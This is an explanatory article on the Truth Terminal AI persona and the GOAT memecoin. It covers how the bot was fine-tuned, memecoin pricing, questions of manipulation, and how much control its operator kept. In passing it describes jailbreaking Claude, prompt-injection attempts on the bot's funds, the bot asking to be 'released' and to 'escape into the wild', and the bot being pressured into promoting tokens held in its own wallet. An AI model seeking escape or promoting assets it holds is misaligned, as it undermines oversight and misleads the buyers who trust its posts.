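# Truth Terminal, the GOAT memecoin and the 2024 AI-agent token craze

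## What is Truth Terminal, and how was it made?

Truth Terminal is an AI persona that Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, put on the social network X in June 2024. That October, the account endorsed a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). The coin's market value passed $1 billion about a month later, and gifts of tokens from strangers made the persona's wallet worth millions of dollars.

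Truth Terminal runs on a large language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes the mechanism. Given a sequence of words, the model computes the probability of every possible next word. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude is a model of this kind inside a larger program, which lays out the conversation like a theatre script and has the model write one character's lines. The model computes only when it receives new text, so a person or another program has to keep supplying it.

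Developers shape how a chatbot behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Companies fine-tune models to make them helpful and to discourage offensive or dangerous output, but anyone who can download a model, such as one from Meta's Llama series, can fine-tune it to do the opposite. A jailbreak uses a cleverly written prompt to get past a model's guardrails without changing the model. Shanahan and Singler think "jailbreak" is slightly the wrong word for Claude 3 Opus, the Claude model in this story, because coaxing it to say strange things was more a matter of "shaping the vibe" of the conversation.

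A crypto wallet is in practice a secret key that lets its holder spend the coins at a public address on a shared ledger. Anyone can send coins to that address without the holder's permission, and the system doesn't check whether a person or a program controls it. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and its price depends on how much attention it gets. Sites such as pump.fun let anonymous users create memecoins and offer them for trade.

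### The Infinite Backrooms

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, and Ayrey began talking to it through the company's developer interface. Blake Dodge recounts this in Mike Solana's *Slop World*, a March 2025 issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires. Ayrey would raise a subject such as sex or consciousness and gently push the model to go deeper. He then set two copies of the model talking to each other to free up his evenings. On 19 March, he announced the Infinite Backrooms, a website with their conversations.

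Each copy received the other's output as though a human user had typed it. According to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, one Claude pretended to be a command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer, and the other Claude typed the instructions. To set up the pretend command line, Ayrey used a prompt that Karan Malhotra, founder of the AI group Nous Research, had posted on X a few days before. The prompt makes Claude simulate a fictional computer that can create worlds. One copy might ask to open a file, and the other would make up the contents, which the first would then respond to. No real computer was involved, so neither copy's mistakes were corrected. When Shanahan mistyped a file name in a similar set-up, Claude ran the non-existent file anyway, whereas a real computer would have returned an error.

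The setup is simple enough for others to copy. *UniversalBackrooms*, a replication by the programmer jsonallen, uses two Opus models by default and allows each up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn. It sets no limit on the number of turns, so the conversation runs until one model writes a stop code. Ayrey's settings may have differed.

A human wrote the start of the loop but took no turns once it was running. In the opening message of one early conversation, the writer told the exploring Claude that another instance had found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating", invited it to explore "the boundaries of your cognition", and promised to guide the conversation step by step. The replication drops that promise because it would not always be true and jsonallen did not want to be dishonest to the models. The opening message makes it doubtful that the exploring Claude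 was in its default state, as Know Your Meme says it apparently was. Ayrey also told Solana's newsletter that his prompting had steeped one of the two models in themes of self-awareness and consciousness.

The site held over 200 conversations within a few weeks and eventually about 9,000. Ayrey says about a third converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In some, the two copies simulated dissolving into the void, or tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences. One conversation turned to Goatse, a sexually explicit shock image of a man stretching his anus, which internet pranksters have tricked people into opening since about 1999. That conversation produced mock scriptures, the "Goatse Gospels" or "Gnosis of Goatse", that present the image as a divine revelation.

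### From a mock paper to a trained model

On 20 April 2024 Ayrey published "When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism", a spoof research paper credited to himself and Claude Opus. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline from October 2024, gives its institutional home as the "Department of Divine Shitposting" at the "University of Unbridled Speculation". In an October 2024 post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, Ayrey said that two AIs had produced a "maladaptive meme virus" by talking to each other, and that his writing of the paper had "ensouled" it into a language model. By his account, then, the Backrooms influenced Truth Terminal through his own writing.

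Truth Terminal began as Ayrey's attempt to make an AI clone of himself that could keep talking to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By his account he "fucked up the code", which oversampled the moments when something he said made Claude refuse, so these provocations made up most of the training data. The result was what Solana's newsletter calls the teenage version of him, crude, attention-seeking and preoccupied with memes, rather than an earnest, curious double.

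Sources disagree about what text the model was trained on. Blockworks names the Backrooms transcripts, the spoof paper and the darker parts of the internet. Walker's October 2025 BBC feature, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that Ayrey used transcripts of his own attempts to talk Claude Opus into saying things it shouldn't. Ayrey had used those chats as a diary, covering memes, past relationships and his experiences with plant psychedelics. The second account is much better supported. It comes from Ayrey and fits what he told Solana's newsletter, and only his own side of a conversation could have been used to clone him or contained the requests that Claude refused.

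It is less clear whether the training data also included Backrooms text. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew's interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, records Ayrey's estimate of the total as "maybe 500 megabytes". At about six bytes to an English word, that is more than 80 million words, or nearly two thousand conversations as long as the 43,000-word one Shanahan held with Claude over two days that March. Ayrey had had the model for three and a half months, so either his files contained a great deal of repetition, as happens when software saves the whole conversation again at every turn, or they included a lot of text from somewhere other than his own chats. The Backrooms would be the obvious source. Shanahan and Singler's wording, "material arising from those conversations", would cover either case.

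In June 2024, Truth Terminal was most likely running on Llama 3, which Meta had released that April. Many reports name Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version on 23 July, five weeks after Truth Terminal's first post, so the model posting in June must have been an older one. Agnew gives only "Llama 70b", which could also mean Llama 2, since it came in a 70-billion-parameter size too. Ayrey could have moved the persona to Llama 3.1 later.

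Ayrey does not think the fine-tuning created the personality. He told Walker that it brought out the edgiest part of what Llama had already learned from the web, and that the output ranges well beyond anything he had discussed with Claude. This plausibly explains the vocabulary and humour, since Meta's training data is far larger than the 500 megabytes used for fine-tuning. It explains less well why this model keeps returning to Goatse and to Ayrey himself.

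The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* counted 40 likes on it four months later. That entry mistakenly calls the bot a Claude model. Solana's newsletter says the model and the account were both created in July, and that the account had 8,000 followers in the first week. The newsletter most likely dates the beginning from when people started to notice. The first mention of Goatse came on 7 July, in a reply consisting of the phrase "goatse_gospels". Throughout, the model drafted the posts and Ayrey approved what went out.

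### Did the religion come from the models or from Ayrey?

Ayrey has described the Goatse religion as the work of "two AIs yapping with each other", while Walker writes that Ayrey's goading helped it along. Both accounts can be true, because the scriptures' mystical style and obscene subject may have different origins.

There is good evidence that Claude adopts this manner with little prompting. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report of test results released with a new model, for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers had two instances of the model talk to each other, with prompts as minimal as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the pair soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average. By the thirtieth turn most had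 moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space standing for silence. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions in automated safety tests, which gave the model specific and sometimes harmful tasks. A researcher who ran similar open-ended conversations said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them went from philosophy to gratitude to something like bliss.

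When the researchers let the two instances end the conversation, the instances stopped after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. Reaching that stage therefore seems to depend partly on an endless loop like the one in the Backrooms, which is a human design choice.

Opus 4 is also a later model than the one Ayrey used. Its training data may have included the Backrooms transcripts, which had been public for a year by then, and Shanahan and Singler describe how AI-written text posted online can shape later models in this way. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic cites earlier sightings by the X user @repligate. @repligate had remarked on the recurring themes in the Backrooms on the day they opened, when Claude 3 had been out for two weeks.

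Evidence from Claude 3 Opus itself suggests a larger role for the human. In the two long conversations that Shanahan and Singler analyse, Shanahan brought in Buddhism and repeatedly urged the model to go further. Claude wrote in whispers only when Shanahan did, and took the name of Maitreya, the future Buddha, after Shanahan had asked it to incarnate Maitreya. The post *Is Claude a mystic?* asks how much of Claude's spiritual output comes from prompting, or from people choosing the striking passages afterwards, and tries a deliberately silly opening, a text adventure called "Banana Quest". The post presents the tendency as consistent but concedes that the evidence so far is "not especially convincing".

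Nothing in Anthropic's results resembles the obscene subject. When two Claudes talk without direction, their conversations tend to become meditative. The most common words include "eternal", "dance" and "love", and the model almost never referred to supernatural entities. A gospel about a shock image from 1999 seems much more likely to have come from Ayrey, who grew up on the internet forums of the early 2000s. Walker's remark about goading also suggests this, though it does not establish who first typed the word. Ayrey then picked this conversation from a large collection, wrote a paper about it, and trained a model on data that included his requests for Goatse memes.

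### Marc Andreessen's grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was among the account's first few dozen followers. On 8 July 2024 Ayrey posted about what Truth Terminal would do with $5 million, and Andreessen shared the post with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". The account replied by repeating the plan. Later that day it announced that the two men were discussing "buying me and releasing me". It set the condition that it could keep making fart jokes, writing poetry and contemplating the "goatse singularity", and in another post it offered to buy Andreessen.

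Walker lists requests for money for hardware, extra technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey, along with a plan to set up a money-making operation and win "a chance to escape into the wild". Solana's newsletter lists a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". In the same public thread, Andreessen agreed to a single payment of $50,000 in bitcoin, which he later described on his podcast as a "no-strings attached grant". By that description, he neither bought a share in the persona nor set it a task. An anonymous user created GOAT three months later.

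Ayrey told Walker that before paying, Andreessen contacted him privately to find out whether Truth Terminal was truly autonomous, and sent the bitcoin once he was satisfied. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC's request for comment, so Ayrey is the only source for this, and how Andreessen checked is unknown. The podcast page by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*, calls the bot "autonomous" and says it generates its posts "independently". Ayrey had written on X in mid-July, within days of the grant, that there was "no unsupervised posting yet".

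## How did GOAT rise, and was the market manipulated?

On 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal wrote on X about a "new species of goatse" and said that "Goatseus Maximus will fulfill the prophecies of the ancient memeers". A few hours later, someone launched a coin with that name on pump.fun. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, traced the launch to a wallet with an anonymous owner and an address beginning with EZX7c. The coin's description on pump.fun called GOAT "the first meme created by @Truth_Terminal".

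Ayrey then told the bot, "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin". ("Degens", from "degenerates", is slang for reckless crypto traders.) Truth Terminal replied with an endorsement, which Ayrey approved, as he did its other posts. It also urged the traders to build a goatse metaverse and promised to buy a virtual house there.

Another X user prompted the account to set up a wallet on the Solana blockchain, and it posted an address. The model could only write posts, so it couldn't have opened the wallet itself, and Ayrey later confirmed that he managed it. On 12 October, the wallet received more than 1.9 million GOAT as a gift. People also sent other memecoins, possibly as marketing, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by Arkham, a company that tracks crypto wallets. On 15 October, Arkham valued the wallet at about $656,000, of which $635,000 was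 GOAT.

Andreessen's July grant made people wonder whether he was behind the coin. He wrote that he had "nothing to do with the $GOAT memecoin" and owned none of it. Unchained reported that traders took even his denial as good news.

### How pump.fun sets a price

A brand-new coin has no market yet, so pump.fun's software sells it according to a formula, known as a bonding curve. Buyers pay in SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, give the formula as:

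*x* × *y* = *k*

Here *x* is the amount of SOL in a reserve, *y* is the number of tokens in it, and *k* is a constant. The price of a token at any moment is *x* / *y*. Every purchase adds SOL to the reserve and takes tokens out, which raises the price, and every sale does the reverse.

The curve starts with *x* at 30 SOL and *y* at 1,073 million tokens. The 30 SOL and about 280 million of the tokens are "virtual", meaning they exist only in the formula. The virtual SOL keeps the starting price above zero. Once buyers have put in 85 SOL, *x* is 115, *y* is 280 million, and the price is (115/30)², or about 14.7, times its starting level. Leaving fees aside, the first SOL buys 34.6 million tokens and the 85th buys only 2.5 million.

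At this point the coin "graduates". The software moves the 85 SOL and 207 million tokens it has held back into an ordinary liquidity pool. The same formula sets the price there, but both reserves are now real.

Marino and colleagues describe the system as it worked in September 2025, and the exact amounts may have been different for GOAT. In late 2024, graduating coins went to an exchange called Raydium. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025) found that fewer than 2 percent of pump.fun coins graduated in the last quarter of that year. It also says that pump.fun put $17,000 into each new Raydium pool and locked it there permanently. A creator therefore couldn't withdraw the pool's money, although early buyers could still sell their tokens into it.

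Those early buyers had a large advantage. Gafarov (2026) points out in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* that all the real SOL in a curve comes from its buyers, so an early buyer's profit is a transfer from later ones. If GOAT followed the usual path, the people who bought on the curve together paid in about $17,000 for four-fifths of all the tokens. At the November peak, that share was worth over $1 billion on paper.

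It also means that giving the bot 1.93 million tokens could have cost less than $200, even at the highest price on the curve. Anyone who bought at that stage could give some tokens away, keep a larger holding, and gain far more than the gift cost if the bot kept talking about the coin.

### The price from October 2024 to 2026

GOAT passed $300 million in market value in its first week. By 24 October, when Fortune (2024) reported on the frenzy, GOAT had set off a rush of other AI-themed memecoins, and the sector, including GOAT, was worth more than $2 billion. The price peaked in mid-November, and a December article in Fortune (2024) described GOAT as old news. Later prices come from MarketBeat, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. There are almost exactly 1 billion tokens, so a price of $1 means a market value of about $1 billion. The fourth column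 gives the paper value of the 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet. For dates when the bot's holdings are unknown, it gives what the same number of tokens would be worth.

| Date | Price | Market value | 1.93 million GOAT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 (low) | $0.00002 | $19,500 | $38 | CoinMarketCap |
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $330 million | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 16 October 2024 | $0.27 | $268 million | $517,000 | Unchained |
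| 24 October 2024 | $0.72 | $722 million | $1.4 million | Fortune |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December 2024 | $0.51 | $510 million | $980,000 | Fortune |
| 4 September 2025 | $0.08 | $78.5 million | $152,000 | MarketBeat |
| 2026 (day unknown) | $0.019 | $18.9 million | $36,000 | CoinMarketCap |
| 2026 (day unknown) | $0.014 | $14.1 million | $27,000 | CoinGecko |

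Truth Terminal's GOAT holdings reached $1 million in value when the price first hit $0.52, between 16 and 24 October. It was called the first AI millionaire on that basis.

Walker's BBC feature gives two much higher peak values for the wallet, $50 million and $66 million. The October gift can't explain either, since it was worth only $2.6 million at GOAT's highest price. Reaching $50 million in GOAT alone would have taken about 37 million tokens at that price, 19 times as many as Arkham counted. If the BBC's figures are right, nearly all of the value was in tokens that arrived later, whether more GOAT or other coins. Arkham's October data can't show which peak is correct.

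### Why the market value misleads

All of these are paper values. Steve Newman made this point in his newsletter amistrongeryet within days of the launch, after a post about the bot's fortune went viral. He imagined issuing 150,000,001 "Stevecoins" and selling one to a friend for a dollar. The market price would then be $1 and his remaining coins would be worth $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay him that much for them. He added that the bot's wealth came from free gifts, not from trading with Andreessen's $50,000.

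GOAT's price had more real trading behind it than Stevecoin's. On 16 October, Unchained found that about 20,000 wallets held GOAT and that $120 million worth had changed hands in 24 hours, so many people were paying the market price. It is harder to tell how much a large holder could have got by selling. GOAT's market value was then $268 million, but its two main pools on Raydium held only about $5.6 million between them, counting both the SOL and the GOAT.

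The pool formula gives a rough answer. Treat the two pools as one, with $2.8 million in SOL on one side and $2.8 million in GOAT, or 10.4 million tokens, on the other. Assume that no new buyers turn up, and ignore fees. Someone who sells *q* tokens into a pool that already holds *Y* tokens and *X* dollars' worth of SOL gets

*X* × *q* / (*Y* + *q*)

dollars. This follows from keeping the product of the two reserves constant, and it matches the trade formula in Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*.

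The bot's 1.93 million tokens, worth $517,000 on paper, would have sold for about $436,000, and the sale would have lowered the price by 29 percent. Selling a tenth of all GOAT, worth $26.8 million on paper, would have raised only about $2.5 million and lowered the price by 99 percent. Sellers could never have taken out more than the $2.8 million in SOL, about 1 percent of the market value, however many tokens they sold.

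This result assumes that someone sells everything at once. With $120 million a day in trading, a holder could have got much more by selling gradually to new buyers. But that depends on new buyers continuing to arrive, and a memecoin attracts them only while people are paying attention to it. Edward Wilson, a memecoin trader who works for the analytics firm Nansen, told Unchained that it was "anybody's guess" how long GOAT would hold people's attention.

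### Was GOAT a pump and dump?

In a pump and dump, someone who holds an asset talks it up and then sells to the people who believed them. Gafarov, who studied 200,443 pump.fun launches over four days in September 2026, calls a scheme "pump-and-dump-like" only if a group of wallets acts in coordination, the price rises fast and then falls fast, and the group takes out more money than it put in. Even then, Gafarov avoids the word "manipulation", because it requires intent and a wrongful effect on the price, and blockchain records can't show either.

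Ayrey is the obvious suspect, since he approved the posts that promoted the coin and held some of it himself. On 21 October 2024, he disclosed that he had 1.25 million GOAT. His tokens and the bot's together made up only about 0.3 percent of the supply, but selling them all at once in the pool described above would have cut the price by 41 percent. At the November peak, Ayrey's own tokens were worth $1.7 million on paper.

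The gifts also gave the account a reason to keep promoting coins. Blockworks reported that hundreds of people had spent months pitching their tokens to the bot, and the viral post that Newman discussed said people were sending it new memecoins in the hope that it would "pump them". The bot first endorsed GOAT two days before it received the large gift, so the gift can't have been payment for that endorsement unless it was arranged beforehand, and there's no evidence that it was. From 12 October, though, every post the bot made about GOAT promoted a coin held in its own wallet.

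One such post attracted particular suspicion. On 21 October, after the price had been falling for some time, the account wrote "The ticker is $GOAT" (a ticker is the short code under which a coin trades). Some people concluded that Ayrey had stepped in to prop up the price. This story comes from an unpublished Wikipedia draft, which is a weak source. The price did rise over the next few days, but so did other AI coins, and several older memecoins on Solana also gained more than 20 percent that week, so there is no good way to separate the post's effect from the general enthusiasm.

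Ayrey made his disclosure on the same day. According to IQ.wiki, he said that his tokens were gifts and that he hadn't traded them. He wrote that he hoped to benefit from the coin, but that trading on his "insider knowledge" of how it worked went against his integrity. He also promised to move the bot's wallet into a trust or similar legal entity and to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to decide what to do with them. Buyers could now see his interest in the coin, although the disclosure came eleven days after the launch.

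Receiving the tokens as gifts is a weaker defence for Ayrey than it may seem, because he would profit from selling them at any price. His motive to promote the coin was therefore at least as strong as a buyer's. The gifts do mean that he didn't buy cheaply before promoting it, as someone running a pump and dump normally would.

Whether Ayrey sold matters more. By 16 October the bot's wallet had sold nothing, and on 21 October Ayrey said he hadn't sold either. Up to then, people with a stake in the coin had promoted it, but there was no sign of a dump. This evidence doesn't support the charge that Ayrey ran a pump and dump, although he did have a conflict of interest.

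His defenders can also cite GOAT's wide ownership. Blockworks put the ten largest holders at 10.1 percent of the supply, and Unchained put the top 50 at 30.5 percent. By comparison, the top ten addresses held more than 97 percent of the token from World Liberty Financial, a crypto project that Donald Trump backed. If those figures reflect separate owners, no single GOAT holder could have crashed the price as easily as an insider with most of the supply.

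But one person can control hundreds of addresses. Luo and colleagues describe how a coin's creator can fund a batch of new wallets, launch the coin, and use software to buy through all of them at once so that the holdings look unrelated. Other bots trade the same amount back and forth to fake activity, or post excited comments. Gafarov cites a dataset of Solana tokens in which coordinated accounts held, on average, more than a third of the supply. None of the sources shows that this happened with GOAT, but a count of its largest addresses can't rule it out.

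The anonymous creator and the earliest buyers are therefore more plausible suspects for market manipulation than Ayrey. They could buy at bonding-curve prices, had a strong motive to send the bot a gift, and disclosed nothing. The evidence against them is only circumstantial, because their identities and the amounts they sold are unknown.

### The hack of Ayrey's account

On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote a new coin called Infinite Backrooms (IB). In *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, Thuo (2024) attributes the break-in to a SIM swap. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number to another SIM card and can then receive the victim's login codes. IB reached a market value of $25 million and then lost 98 percent of it. The hackers made about $600,000, or 2.4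 percent of the peak value, which is another sign of how little of a coin's market value can be turned into cash.

Someone who wanted to sell a worthless coin to his own followers could also claim a hack as a cover story, so tracing the money helps show whether this hack was real. The online investigator ZachXBT (2024), in *ZachXBT's latest investigation*, followed the money on the blockchain and found that the attackers had kept control of the account for several days, promoted six coins, including IB, and taken $2.178 million in all.

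One wallet that had bought these coins sent 169 SOL to a deposit address at an online casino the day after the hack began. ZachXBT linked that address to money from the hacked accounts of McDonald's, the singer Usher, the actor Dean Norris and a Japanese aquarium. Proceeds from the Ayrey hack also funded a coin that was later promoted on the rapper Wiz Khalifa's hacked account.

In a thread on 27 November, reported by The Defiant, ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player known as Serpent of masterminding the scams and taking about $3.5 million in total. The accusation comes from a single investigator and relies partly on matching the times of deposits and withdrawals. The evidence that the hack was real is stronger, because it doesn't depend on who Serpent is. Ayrey is very unlikely to have staged it, since he would have had to share his wallets or his profits with people who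 had broken into the McDonald's account two months earlier.

The IB coin's promoters bought early, used a trusted account to attract buyers, and sold almost at once, so it meets all three of Gafarov's conditions. GOAT, by contrast, took more than five weeks to reach its peak and still had more than a third of its peak value a month later, and nobody has traced its early profits to the people who promoted it.

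### What US regulators said about memecoins

Buyers who felt cheated over GOAT would have had little help from US securities law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, dated 27 February 2025, compares memecoins to collectibles and concludes that typical ones are not securities. Sellers therefore don't have to register them, and federal securities law doesn't protect their buyers.

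The reasoning relies on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, SEC v. Howey. Under that test, an arrangement is an investment contract, and so a security, if people put money into an enterprise and reasonably expect to profit from the managerial work of others. The staff argue that memecoin buyers are betting on the mood of the market rather than funding an enterprise. A footnote adds that promoters probably don't turn a coin into a security if all they do is hype it on social media and get trading platforms to list it.

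A post such as "The ticker is $GOAT" closely fits that footnote. Ayrey complicated matters by promising a project roadmap on 21 October, because the statement's exclusion is weaker where promoters indicate that they will do managerial work that buyers could expect to profit from. But he hadn't issued GOAT, and he described it as a "community meme" around his work, so it would be hard to argue that buyers were funding an enterprise of his.

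The staff's view has no legal force and does not settle the facts of any particular coin. The staff also note that other federal agencies and the states can still pursue fraud under their own laws, which would cover something like the IB scam. The lawyers Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues read the statement as also putting most memecoins beyond the SEC's fraud enforcement, and think it is still unclear who will oversee them. GOAT also involved a more ordinary conflict of interest, because Ayrey approved the bot's posts while holding the coin they promoted. Buyers had to rely mainly on his promise not to trade on what he knew.

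## How much did the AI decide, and how much did Andy Ayrey?

The model behind Truth Terminal wrote the posts, and Ayrey decided which ones the public saw. He also controlled the wallet and chose which of the bot's stated wishes to act on. He said most of this on X in 2024, though many GOAT buyers seem to have missed it.

### How a post reached X

*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), reports Ayrey's description of what the model read before each post. The model received a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages, and Ayrey picked the ones it would answer.

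The model then produced several candidates. Because the software picks each word according to probabilities, running the same model on the same text usually gives a different result each time. Ayrey calls these alternatives "branches". He told Agnew that he selects branches, has the model continue from the most interesting parts, and works his way towards "branches of novelty". This gave him more control than accepting or rejecting finished posts. For example, someone who chooses between two continuations five times in a row selects one of 32 possible endings without writing any of the text.

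Ayrey also held some candidates back. In July 2024 he said that the bot's "tweets are its own" but that he checked them for "isms and infohazards", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. "Isms" are prejudices such as racism, and an infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. He allowed sexual jokes, but if the model was about to post something truly horrible, such as a call to riot, he had it generate more responses until he found a better one. Otherwise, he told Walker, he couldn't "cheat" and had to "let it tweet", so he tried to choose the response that best represented the AI's intent.

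By October 2025, the model was reading X through World Interface, a program Ayrey had devised. By his account, the program gives the model something like its own computer, with applications, web access and a way to reach other AIs. This presumably made the model less dependent on Ayrey for material to read, but it still couldn't post without him. Ayrey said full autonomy would be easy to set up but "irresponsible".

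Pirate Wires reported in March 2025 that Ayrey had also added a filter to reduce the bot's exchanges about crypto. The bot had once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey approved that post like the others, his checks for bigotry and dangerous information did little to stop strangers from pressuring the bot into advertising.

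### How selection shapes a persona

An operator can give a persona a strong character without writing any of its lines. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's candidate posts mention Goatse, and that the operator reads 20 candidates before choosing one. The chance that at least one of the 20 mentions it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. An operator who picks a Goatse post whenever one turns up will publish the subject in 64 percent of posts, almost thirteen times the rate at which the model produces it. An operator who dislikes the subject can keep it out almost entirely, because 20 candidates will practically never all mention it. The same model could therefore look obsessed with Goatse or indifferent to it.

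These numbers are only illustrative. The full logs, including the candidates Ayrey rejected, are not public, so outsiders can't measure how selective he was. Selection is also limited to what the model writes, and the training data had already made Goatse a likely subject.

Ayrey's two descriptions of his method favour different kinds of output. Choosing the answer that best represents the AI's intent should favour what the model writes most often, while steering towards novelty favours what it writes rarely. If he usually chose novelty, the public saw the model's oddest output rather than a fair sample.

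Ayrey's choices about what to publish also affected what the model wrote next. People replied to the posts, some of those replies were fed back to the model, and language models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read. In a post quoted by IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote that "audience reinforcement" put "evolutionary pressure" on the character. As Shanahan and Singler explain, a language model doesn't learn from its conversations as they happen. Unless Ayrey retrained the model, the audience could affect only the text it was given and his sense of what was worth publishing.

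### Did the model really endorse GOAT?

Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT, and compared the answers. He said it endorsed the coin "basically in all of the branches", so he approved the post.

If this is accurate, choosing a different candidate would not have changed the answer. Even a few unanimous answers are informative, because a model that endorsed the coin half the time would give five endorsements in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But Ayrey is the only witness, and he hasn't said how many answers he looked at.

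Repeated sampling also can't reveal a bias that all the samples share. The bot had promised to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus "until I manifest it into existence". CoinDesk (2024) reported that several X users then replied with the coin's address and the words "Manifestation complete". Ayrey's message credited the bot with having "goaded the degens" into making the coin. If the model's input included any of this, an endorsement was the obvious way to continue the story.

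A better test would have put the question in less flattering terms, for example by telling the model that a stranger was using its joke to take money from its followers. Ayrey hasn't reported trying this. Later that October, he said he did "not inject messaging into its prompting". That is hard to reconcile with what he told the bot about the coin, unless he meant only hidden instructions.

### Who controlled the money and the goals

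The table separates four powers that the phrase "autonomous AI" tends to run together.

| Power | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the posts | The model, answering posts that Ayrey picked | The model, reading X through World Interface |
| Choosing what to publish | Ayrey | Ayrey |
| Holding the wallet keys | Ayrey | Several people, with a foundation as the intended owner |
| Setting goals | The model wrote wish lists, and Ayrey chose what to pursue | The same, with human advisers |

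The bot could attract money just by writing. It once asked for a share of a new token, partly to pay for a film about Goatse. Someone promptly created a coin called SCOOP and sent the bot the share it had asked for. Blockworks reported that these tokens were worth over $7 million on paper one morning and $4.4 million soon afterwards.

The model couldn't spend any of the funds because it couldn't sign transactions. Many people tried to get at the funds through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Lazar called these attempts pointless, since the bot could act only through Ayrey.

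In November 2024, Ayrey began moving the funds to a multisignature wallet, which requires several keys to approve a payment. The keys were spread among people in different places. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk* quotes his promise of "no trades, buys, and sells" before a clear public statement on how the wallet would be governed.

On 21 January 2025, the wallet sold some of its Fartcoin, another coin inspired by the bot's posts, to an anonymous buyer, and the proceeds went into GOAT. Ayrey and a financial committee had been discussing how to manage the holdings since early January, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). After he announced the sale, GOAT rose 16 percent in a day and Fartcoin fell by about as much, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus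 Maximus*. Ayrey described the new arrangements for governing the wallet in the same post. Unless he had published them earlier, the trade came before the statement he had promised.

It is harder to say where the bot's goals came from. In a conversation on the Infinite Backrooms site, quoted by The Daily Dot, it listed self-improvement, more computing power, a token launch to raise $5 million, weird films and an "existential hope lab". Ayrey called himself a "trafficker of existential hope", so at least one of these goals probably came from him through the training data. The token launch may have been a shared idea too. Lazar writes that Ayrey had signalled an intention to do something like it in August, although Ayrey denies having created GOAT.

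Ayrey says he asks the bot what it wants and then tries to do it. He still decides which requests are reasonable. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin*, a second-hand account with at least one wrong date, reports that he compared the wallet to the "trust fund of a child star".

### The spelling mistake and the website

On 20 October 2024, the account posted about "grouops of meditating monks". Many followers decided that an AI would never misspell a word, so a person must be writing the posts. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* (Hoang, 2024) reports that GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* puts the fall at nearly 60 percent, to $0.21. With a billion tokens in existence, the fall cut GOAT's market value by $200 million to $300 million.

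Language models do make spelling mistakes, contrary to what the traders thought, so a misspelling is very weak evidence of a human author. Ayrey explained that the bot's spelling "gets worse the longer it reads twitter" because it starts to imitate what it has read. Even Claude 3 Opus, a polished commercial model, wrote "Extracing" for "Extracting" in one of Shanahan's conversations.

The fall suggests that many buyers were paying for a coin with an AI author behind it. Ayrey had said three months earlier that he filtered the posts. On the day of the spelling mistake, an X user also drafted a Community Note, a correction that other users can vote to display under a post. The note described the bot as "semi-autonomous" and its content as "curated and posted by its human creator", according to the copy in Birdwatch Archive (2024). Buyers who knew this had accepted that a person chose the posts,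 but sold because they suspected that a person was also writing them.

GOAT soon recovered to between $0.33 and $0.39. Ayrey's explanation may have helped, but so may his promise the same day not to sell his GOAT yet, or the bot posting the coin's ticker.

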